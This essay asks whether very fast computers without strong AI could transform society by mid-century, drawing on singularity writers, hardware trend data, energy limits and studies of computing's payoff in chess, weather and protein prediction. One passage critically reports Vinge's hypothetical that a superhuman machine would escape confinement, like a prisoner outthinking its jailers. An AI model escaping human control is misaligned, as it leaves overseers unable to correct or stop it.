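# Whether very fast computers alone, without strong AI, could transform society by mid-century

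## What the question asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technical change becomes so fast, or so strange, that the human world after it no longer resembles the one before. Writers use the term in two ways. In the first, progress in general keeps accelerating until it transforms society. In the second, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and this causes the upheaval. Forecasts often mix the two because both rely on the long, steady rise in computer speed. The question here is how much of what these forecasts describe could still happen by about 2050 if computers became very fast but nobody built a machine more intelligent than people.

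The idea of general acceleration goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians Ulam and von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the ever-accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation and does not date it. He borrowed the term from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function's values come arbitrarily close to every number. The memoir describes von Neumann's work on electronic computers and a theory of automata, but the sentence about the singularity does not mention machine intelligence.

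Thirty-five years later, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but distanced himself from it. He thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the matter. Without it, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge is directly saying that speed would not be enough, though he makes the remark in a parenthesis and does not argue for it.

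Vinge's article also has a longer sketch of such a world. He thought that if machine minds were impossible, or needed far more computing power than anyone could build, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress. This sketch makes a stronger claim than the remark about a glut, because the lack of intelligent machines limits the speed of the hardware as well as its uses.

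In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the sense he takes as central, machines more intelligent than people design still more intelligent machines. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. Only the loose sense, which is also the vaguest, allows for a singularity without strong AI.

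### Speed, intelligence and transformation

Raw speed is the number of operations a computer performs per second, whatever the program does with them. As raw speed increases, throughput (the total work the computer does per second) may grow a thousandfold while latency (the delay before a particular result arrives) hardly improves.

Strong AI here means a machine with general ability at or above the human level. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase differently, for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. We can leave that dispute open because, as Chalmers points out, systems that produce superintelligent outputs would change the world whether or not they were conscious. He therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A narrow system is a program, hand-written or learned, that is good at one kind of task, such as playing chess, and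 cannot take on others.

"Transform" is the hardest word in the question to define. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written to guide Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, defines transformative AI as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The same standard works for faster computing.

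"Transform" sets a far higher bar here than in everyday talk of technological revolutions. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the two world wars, and the "second and third industrial revolutions" (electricity and mass production, then the spread of computers). By this standard, the spread of computers from a few laboratories into every office and pocket was not transformative, even though computers became enormously faster over the same period. This is evidence against the view that speed alone would be enough. A further rise in speed might still cross a threshold that the earlier one did not reach, but anyone who argues this has to say what the threshold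 is.

The comparison with past revolutions is also imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines several definitions of this kind and finds it far from obvious what it would mean for an advance to bring about change on that scale. Economic forecasters avoid this problem by specifying a growth rate. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) cites the definition his colleague Ajeya Cotra used, which is AI that makes gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson's own threshold for "explosive growth" is 30%.

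World output has grown about 3% a year since 1900, a rate at which it doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two or three years. A companion post, Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates this speedup with past changes. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken four years.

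A tenfold rise in annual growth fits the historical comparison fairly well. In the long-run series that Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold rise would therefore match the last one, which spanned all of industrialisation. The early figures are very uncertain. The measure also misses some of what Karnofsky meant to include. His more detailed definition includes surveillance or autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive such a transition, and these could transform the world without making output grow quickly.

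### Three readings of "fast computers alone"

In Reading A, the plainest, conventional programs such as weather models, payroll systems and chip-design tools stay as they are but run on hardware that is perhaps a million times faster. Users may run the weather model on a finer grid or simulate many more candidate chip designs, but the programs gain no new kind of ability.

Reading B also includes narrow learned systems, programs that acquire their skill from data. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so that more speed "with no other relevant changes" does not count as more intelligence. That separation is easy to keep for a hand-written program but harder for a learned one, because the developer can use extra speed for training and end up with a program that is better as well as faster.

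Reading B also fits Karnofsky's definition better than reading A does. Two of the routes in his detailed version require something close to strong AI: systems that could do everything human scientists do in developing a transformative technology, or systems that could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. But he says AI might also be transformative while lacking many human abilities, if it outperformed people in a few sufficiently important domains. One of his examples is a system that accelerates progress in one very important area of science but is limited elsewhere. The definition therefore allows for transformation without strong AI, but it does not show that any such area exists or that faster hardware would produce the system.

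General-purpose language models don't fit this scheme well. A single model can translate a letter, write software and summarise a contract, so it is not narrow, but people still dispute whether any of these models has human-level general ability. Counting them under reading B would bring back most of the debate about AI that the question was meant to exclude. They are more relevant to whether a world of very fast computers would remain without strong AI for long.

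Under reading C, a mind of human ability runs at high speed. It might be a detailed simulation of a human brain or a program written from scratch. At a million times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in about half a minute. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and many of the dramatic claims about fast computers depend on it. Chalmers's version of the speed explosion, a feedback loop in which faster computers shorten the time needed to build still faster ones, also falls under this reading because it assumes that human-level AI is already designing the processors.

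Reading C does not fit the question because it assumes strong AI from the start. The question compares a world of faster computers with a world of slower ones, neither of which has strong AI. Reading C instead compares a fast machine mind with an ordinary engineer. The two differ only in speed, so whatever the machine achieves beyond the engineer must be due to speed, but this shows only what speed would add to a human-level mind. Only readings A and B can help show what speed would do without such a mind.

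### Three claims that often travel together

The most modest claim about very fast computers is that they would bring large social change. Few would deny it, since slower computers have already changed how people work, shop and keep up with friends. The claim would hold even in the future Vinge describes, in which society never fully absorbs its technical riches.

A bolder claim is that the change would be transformative in the sense above. Evidence for the modest claim is not evidence for this one. A list of industries that computers have reshaped is evidence of wide effects, but it may tell us nothing about whether world output could grow by 30% a year.

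Vinge also claims that change would outrun human control, describing "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". But control depends on how long people need to notice, understand and stop something a machine is doing, and that reaction time has no fixed relation to economic growth. An economy might double every three years under institutions that still worked. A fast but unintelligent program might do serious damage in the seconds before anyone intervened, yet leave the growth rate unchanged. Vinge argues against confining a superhuman machine by comparing it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. That prisoner is a mind, so the argument belongs to reading C and has little bearing on ordinary software such as a payroll system.

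### Why mid-century

The mid-century date comes largely from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who puts the singularity in 2045. The singularity entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, links that date to projections of exponential trends: Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip), internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, calls this school of thought "accelerating change". Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a given threshold.

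Yudkowsky objects that the method undermines itself. If smarter-than-human machines arrive on schedule, they will speed up progress, and the curve used to predict their arrival will no longer hold. The objection doesn't apply in a world without strong AI, where the curve may well flatten but no superior intelligence will steepen it.

A forecaster can turn a hardware trend into a date for machine intelligence by estimating the computing power of a human brain and counting the doublings needed to reach it. Estimates of that power vary enormously. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another minority suspected a factor of as much as ten billion. If speed doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years (2012) and the larger in about 66 (2058). Most participants accepted the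 roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. Vinge, also extrapolating from hardware, wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky named 2021 in an early forecast, but later disowned both the date and the argument from hardware trends behind it.

Such calculations show, at best, when computers would be fast enough. Chalmers thought hardware extrapolation was a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive, because the biggest bottleneck was that nobody had found the right algorithms. He adds that Kurzweil's estimate for human-level AI rests on when people will be able to emulate an entire brain, and he suspected that most neuroscientists would find it overoptimistic. Karnofsky judged in 2016 that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power, and that this had very limited relevance for forecasting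 what AI could do. Both criticisms count against 2045 as a date for intelligent machines, but much less against it as a date for very fast computers, which are all that readings A and B require.

A second argument, which doesn't mention computers, gives almost the same year. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a simple curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. If the curve is extended, output approaches infinity by 2047. Davidson gives this some weight but counts as evidence against it that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for the last 150 years. The near-agreement with Kurzweil is probably a coincidence, since a curve fitted to output alone doesn't show whether fast computers, intelligent ones or something else would cause the acceleration.

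## How fast computers could be by 2050

Computers have become faster in several ways since the 1970s. One kind of improvement has almost stopped and the others continue at different rates, so a forecast for 2050 depends on the kind of speed being measured.

### What "faster" has meant

Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. The first commercial microprocessor, Intel's 4004, went on sale in 1971 and took 740,000 steps per second. By 2004, desktop processors took nearly four billion. Each increase made existing programs run faster without anyone rewriting them. Clock speeds then stalled, and the fastest desktop chips today reach only about six billion steps per second, in short bursts.

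The rise had depended on two trends. Moore's law concerns only the number of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, explains why smaller components were also faster. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of 1.4 in each direction and lower its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) also falls by this factor. The energy needed to switch the transistor is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of about 2.8. The smaller transistor can also switch 1.4 times as often, so its power use halves. Twice as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

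By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because current would leak through transistors that were meant to be off. At a fixed voltage, each new generation of smaller transistors cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, and the denser, faster chip gives off twice as much heat per unit of area. To limit the heat, manufacturers held clock speeds roughly steady and used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. Moore's law has slowed too, even though chipmakers have employed more and more researchers to sustain it. By 2018, chips had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's prediction implied.

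Since then, most of the gain has been in throughput. A weather model benefits because it divides the atmosphere into cells that different processors can work on at the same time. Graphics and the training of machine-learning models benefit for a similar reason. A calculation in which each step depends on the one before gains almost nothing from extra processors. Many programs include both kinds of work, and if the sequential part takes up even 1% of a program's running time, extra processors can never make the program more than 100 times faster.

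Some of the recent gain also comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two machines are about equally fast at solving equations with 64-bit numbers, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Machine-learning systems can often tolerate the lower precision, but many scientific simulations can't, so they don't benefit from this part of the gain.

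Operations per dollar matter most to people with a fixed budget and plenty of work that can be split into independent parts, such as chemists screening millions of candidate molecules. Operations per joule (the unit of energy) determine how much computing a phone can do on one battery charge and a data centre can do with its power supply.

Latency has improved least. A network switch, for example, is itself a processor, so it stopped getting faster when processors did, according to the course notes *Dennard scaling*. Distance also limits latency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A signal from London to New York takes at least 19 milliseconds, however fast the computers at either end are.

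### What current rates imply

A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, doubling every 1.5 years gives 16 doublings, or about 65,000-fold growth. Doubling every 2.5 years gives about 780-fold growth, and doubling every 4 years gives 64-fold growth. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumed doubling time.

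Recent measured growth in operations per dollar is close to the fastest of these rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). If the central rate continued to 2050, a dollar would buy about 18,000 times as much performance. The two ends of the interval give roughly 145,000 times and 1,400 times.

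Three years of data are weak evidence for a 24-year forecast, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, so much of the trend comes from a single product launch. Prices can also fall without better technology. At the end of 2025, the best-value chip that Epoch AI covers, a Google design, offered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin, but the resulting price drop would be a one-time gain.

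Improvement is slower when measured over longer periods. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

Energy efficiency has followed a similar pattern. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. For AI hardware, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives an improvement of roughly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found 34% a year for the leading AI supercomputers, or a doubling about every 2.4 years. These results are not fully independent, because Epoch's staff worked on both papers. However, a separate study of the Top500, a ranking of conventional supercomputers, implies a similar 31% a year,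 or a doubling about every 2.6 years.

The chip industry's roadmap is much less encouraging about the transistors themselves. The 2022 edition, as Ho and colleagues report it, projects that by 2037 the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres, the voltage will fall only from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of a given length of wire will not fall. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, these changes would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by about 40% over 15 years, allowing about 1.7 times as many operations per joule. At the recent improvement rate of 40% a year, AI chips achieve the same gain in less than two years. To keep up that pace, designers would need to get most of the improvement from other sources, such as more specialised circuits or numbers with even fewer bits.

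Operation counts can also understate progress on a particular task. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Unlike operation counts, the agent measure accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

Overall, the measurements support a current doubling time of about 1.7 to 2.7 years. A doubling time of 1.5 years would require progress to speed up slightly and stay faster until 2050, while one of four years would mean a marked slowdown.

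### Better chips and more chips

The performance of the largest computers has grown much faster than that of the chips inside them. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, so half the growth came from buying more chips.

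Hardware costs for leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years. The sample covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the cost figures are rough, but the result is close to the older trend for graphics processors.

Newer data on individual sites show the same division. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven months, according to two Epoch AI datasets. That is annual growth of about 2.3-fold in power and 3.3-fold in computing. Computing per unit of power therefore grew a little over 1.4-fold a year, in line with the measured improvement in chips, and the rest of the growth in computing came from building bigger sites.

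Building bigger sites can't sustain this growth through 2050. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, counting fuel for vehicles, heating and industry as well as electricity, which is about 67,000 times as much, or 16 doublings. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading machines doubled every year. If this continued, by about 2041 a single computer would use as much energy as the entire world does now. AI chips as a whole would reach that level sooner, in about 2035, if their power needs also doubled every year from the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates it would take to run all those sold by the end of 2025.

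The trend will have to slow well before then, although so far the largest sites have kept ahead of it. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading machine would need one gigawatt in June 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware alone by November 2026. The largest site under construction should have 2,263 megawatts in mid-2028. At that rate, the largest site's power would take about 16 months to double, compared with ten months recently, though larger projects may still appear. Growth in chip sales has also slowed from an exceptional peak. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from around sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

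The largest site today draws about one gigawatt, while the world uses about 20 terawatts, so there is still a lot of room to grow. A machine that used 1% of the world's present energy would draw 200 gigawatts, nearly 200 times as much as that site, but somebody would have to be willing to pay for it. A user whose budget stays the same would get more computing only from better or cheaper chips.

### The room left in silicon

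In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the logarithm, but their estimate is too broad for the difference to matter.) An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

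Most of that gap is out of reach for present designs. One operation requires many transistors to switch, each needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to work reliably, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimated how far CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors, could go once these costs are included. They wrote the energy per operation as

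*E* = *Q* × *N*ₜ + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

Here *Q* is the energy per transistor switch and *N*ₜ the number of switches. *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* the average wire length, *N* the number of wires the chip must charge and *V* the voltage. For each quantity they chose a range of values that an extremely efficient chip might achieve, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and looked at the spread of the results.

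The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 4-bit one, because the work grows with the square of the length in bits. The estimate is therefore equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five, which gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

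This estimate may be too optimistic for programs that use a lot of data. It is based on the short wires inside the part of the chip that does arithmetic, and fetching one bit from main memory now takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. The estimate also leaves out several technologies that could do better, including optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory. Another is reversible logic, which avoids Landauer's minimum by not erasing information and recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. It is possible in principle, but engineers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to use it.

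Allowing for the gains made since 2023, the central estimate leaves room for about a 75-fold improvement in chip efficiency from 2026, with a range of 15-fold to 375-fold at one standard deviation. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the central estimate of the limit by about 2039, eleven years before the end of the forecast.

A limit on energy efficiency would also limit operations per dollar. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips became free, the electricity bill would remain, so the total cost would fall only 11-fold. A further 75-fold gain in energy efficiency would bring the largest possible improvement in operations per dollar to about 800-fold. This assumes that electricity prices stay flat and that electricity still costs about a tenth as much as the chip.

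### What quantum computers would add

Quantum computers are separate from the trends above. They are faster only on problems for which somebody has found a quantum algorithm, a procedure that makes the wrong answers cancel out and leaves the right one likely to appear. The best-known example, Shor's algorithm, factors large numbers in far fewer steps than any known conventional method. On a large enough quantum computer, it would break much of the encryption now in use. Quantum computers could also simulate molecules and materials much faster in some cases, since these are quantum systems.

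The gain for general searching is smaller. Grover's algorithm finds one item among *N* unsorted possibilities in roughly √*N* steps, so a trillion possibilities take fewer than a million steps. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on a search with no structure to exploit. Quantum steps are also slow because the machine must constantly correct errors, and a million-fold saving in steps is cancelled if each step takes a million times as long. A conventional computer can also divide the search among thousands of processors. For payroll, databases and most other everyday software, nobody knows of a useful quantum speed-up. By 2050, quantum computers might be valuable for chemistry and code-breaking, but they are no reason to raise the general figure.

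### A range for 2050

The figures below compare how many operations a dollar buys in 2050 and in 2026. They include the cost of both chips and electricity, and are again based on flat electricity prices and the same starting balance between the two costs. The last row gives the improvement in energy efficiency for each case.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
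| Operations per dollar | 64-fold | about 780-fold | about 65,000-fold |
| Operations per joule | about 15-fold | about 150-fold | at least 5,900-fold |

In the low case, CMOS efficiency stops improving near the pessimistic end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and no other technology replaces CMOS. Chips of a given speed become about 95 times cheaper, perhaps because factories pay off their equipment and competition reduces margins. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, has been doubling only about every four years. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data could therefore gain little more than this 95-fold improvement, even if the price of arithmetic fell much further.

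The middle case continues the older trend in graphics processors almost unchanged. It requires twice the central estimate of the remaining efficiency gains, which is well within the margin of error, and chips about 1,300 times cheaper for the same speed. If efficiency gains stop at the central estimate, the same fall in chip prices gives about a 530-fold improvement. An improvement of a few hundred to a thousand times therefore looks like the most reasonable expectation.

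The high case is much harder to reach. Even if chips were free, it would need an efficiency gain nearly 80 times larger than the central estimate allows. Landauer's bound does not rule this out, but it would probably require reversible logic or another technology outside ordinary CMOS to be in mass production well before 2050. Very cheap electricity would also help. The recent 1.7-year doubling time overstates how reachable this case is, because that trend began when most of the possible efficiency gains were still ahead.

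The largest machines could grow by more than these figures because their owners can also spend more. With the middle case's 150-fold gain in efficiency, a computer drawing 200 gigawatts would perform nearly 30,000 times as many operations per second as the largest site today. A million-fold improvement at constant cost would require a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than even the high case.

Work that must proceed one step at a time will speed up much less. A single processor core now gets only a few percent faster each year at running ordinary programs, and at 3% a year its speed would roughly double by 2050.

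## What extra speed does for programs that are not generally intelligent

How much a program gains from a faster computer depends on how quickly its work grows as the problem gets larger. Some programs can use almost all of the extra speed, while others gain very little from it.

### How work grows with the size of a problem

A payroll program does about the same amount of work for each employee, so its total work grows linearly with the number of employees. A computer 1,000 times faster could run payroll for 1,000 times as many people in the same time. Scientific software often multiplies two square tables of numbers, and the work required by the usual method grows with the cube of the table's width. The faster computer could multiply tables only 10 times as wide in the same time, because 10³ is 1,000.

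Extra speed helps much less when a program's work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a haulage firm wants the most valuable load of parcels that a lorry can carry, and its program checks every possible combination. Each additional parcel doubles the number of combinations, because it can be either on the lorry or off it. Ten more parcels multiply the work by 1,024, so if the old computer could handle 40 parcels, one about 1,000 times faster could handle about 50 in the same time.

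If a program's work grows as *n*^*k*, where *n* is the number of elements in the problem, a computer *s* times faster can handle a problem *s*^(1/*k*) times as large. If the work grows as 2^*n*, the faster computer can handle about log₂ *s* more elements. Both formulas assume that the program can divide its work among many processors, since single processors are barely getting faster.

A better method can change how the work grows with the size of the problem, which extra speed can't do. If all the weights are whole kilograms, the haulage firm's program can find the best load for each smaller weight limit first and reuse those results instead of checking every combination. Its work then grows only with the number of parcels times the weight limit. For other problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of towns, nobody knows a method that always avoids exponential growth.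 Delivery firms settle for a good route, which programs can find quickly, so a faster computer may only shorten the route slightly.

### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates how good each resulting position is. If each player had 10 possible moves per turn, looking one turn further ahead would multiply the number of positions by 10, so a computer 1,000 times faster could look three turns further ahead. The number of positions grows faster in the board game Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess but about 130,000 in Go, so the same speedup would gain little more than one turn.

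Good chess programs skip most possible lines of play and search mainly the promising ones. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Modern programs such as Stockfish 8 play much better, yet they examine only 10 to 100 million a second on an ordinary PC, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020).

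Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. The best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line, from about 1,500 in the mid-1960s to about 3,200 in 2011. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), the rise was steady because computers became exponentially faster, but the work needed to look ahead grew exponentially with the number of turns.

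### Ten times the computing in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure and oil exploration. For each field they collected records of performance and of the computing power behind it. They then fitted a straight line,

performance = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

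in which *b* is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in computing. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F smaller | 94% |
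| Protein structure | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The weather figures come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and its total computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Forecasts for four to seven days ahead improved by similar amounts per tenfold increase in computing power, although computing power explains only 73% of the variation for the seventh day.

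The protein and oil results are much weaker than they look in the table. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a regular contest in protein-structure prediction and found usable computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped two for lack of data and a third, Chevron, because its recorded success rate jumped implausibly between zero and 100%.

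The BP estimate also implies that BP's drilling success rate should have fallen by about four percentage points a year for two decades. It assumes that using up the easy sites lowered the rate by 14 points a year. BP's computing grew by about 70% a year, which would add back only about 10 points a year at 43 points per tenfold increase. Such a decline fits badly with the rise in drilling success across the United States, from 10% of wells in the 1940s to 70% in the 2010s.

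### Faster machines or better methods?

Programmers improved their methods during the same decades in which computers became faster. Fitting a line to performance against computing power therefore attributes to computing the effects of everything that rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their figure for computing implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to make use of it.

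They defend the causal claim mainly by citing experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can test the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a one-hour forecast run for two hours. They add that the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing without good reason to expect better results. Both are good evidence that computing helps, but we can't tell from either how much of the past improvement it caused.

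Thompson and colleagues' own statistical check is less favourable. It compares the change in performance between consecutive data points with the change in computing over the same step, which removes any shared long-term trend. In chess the gain per tenfold increase in computing drops from 242 points to 93, and computing explains only 3% of the variation. In Go the gain holds up fairly well at 209 points, but the share explained falls to 24%. BP's gain halves to 22 percentage points. For weather the effect is statistically significant only for three-day forecasts, where it is 0.21 °F. The protein gain remains, but that result rests on only four changes. Thompson and colleagues reasonably argue that the test is strict, because designers may need years to take full advantage of a new machine.

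A more direct test for chess is to run one program at different speeds, as Hippke (2020) did with Stockfish 8 in *Measuring hardware overhang*. The program was rated about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. It still played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850, when slowed roughly 1,500-fold to the speed of a 1994 desktop PC. That is about 170 points per tenfold change in speed. With better programming, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched Kasparov in 1994, three years before a supercomputer beat him.

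In a follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, eight times as much computing, which matched the improvement in similarly priced processors by 2021. Its rating rose by 189 points, or about 210 per tenfold increase. This closed between 30% and 50% of the gap to Stockfish 13, so better algorithms account for the remaining 50–70%. The old program needed 32 times its original computing to match Stockfish 13. Hippke tested only fast games. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a formula from Stockfish's developers that implies a larger effect of speed, about 330 points per tenfold increase.

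The estimates differ partly because Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that a rating of 1,800 among human players is not the same as 1,800 among programs. The long chess series combines the two, using games against people up to 2006 and games between programs after that. Even so, the experiments found an effect of speed roughly similar to the original 242 points. The claim that computing explains 88% of progress in chess is much less well supported, because better algorithms supplied at least half of the recent gain.

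The protein figure is the least reliable. In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues analyse a test by the group behind Rosetta@home, which uses idle time on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. The group kept its method fixed and generated more candidate structures for each protein. In the regression table, ten times the computing raised the match score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The text reports gains of 3% to 8%, but the table's error margins fit the smaller figures. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods that happened to use more computing.

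### What the middle forecast would buy

Thompson and colleagues found that computing power must grow exponentially to produce linear gains in performance. Under the middle forecast for 2050, a dollar would buy about 780 times as many operations as in 2026. If the paper's fitted trends continue, programs run on a constant budget would gain about 700 Elo points in chess and slightly more in Go, and three-day temperature forecasts would improve by just under 1 °F.

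The other two trend lines can't continue that far. BP's success rate would rise by 124 percentage points, which is impossible. Protein predictions would gain 19 points, but the best systems already score around 90 out of 100.

Progress in weather forecasting would also be slower than in the past. NOAA's computing power grew about 50% a year, or tenfold every five or six years, partly because NOAA spent more. In the middle forecast, the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold only every eight years. The expected improvement in weather predictions falls from about 0.6 °F to 0.4 °F per decade.

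Even this may be too optimistic, since a straight line would eventually take the error below zero. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve on which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by the same percentage, and it matches the data about as well. On this curve, 780 times the computing power reduces a three-day error of 3.0 °F to about 2.4 °F, instead of 2.0 °F.

Whether the gains look linear also depends on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that Elo is logarithmic, so equal steps in rating multiply a player's odds of winning by the same factor. Ten times the computing gives a program about four-to-one odds against its old version, and 780 times gives more than fifty to one. That is a huge gain for someone trying to beat a particular rival. It matters less once a program can beat everyone it needs to beat, and chess programs reached that point against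 people about twenty years ago.

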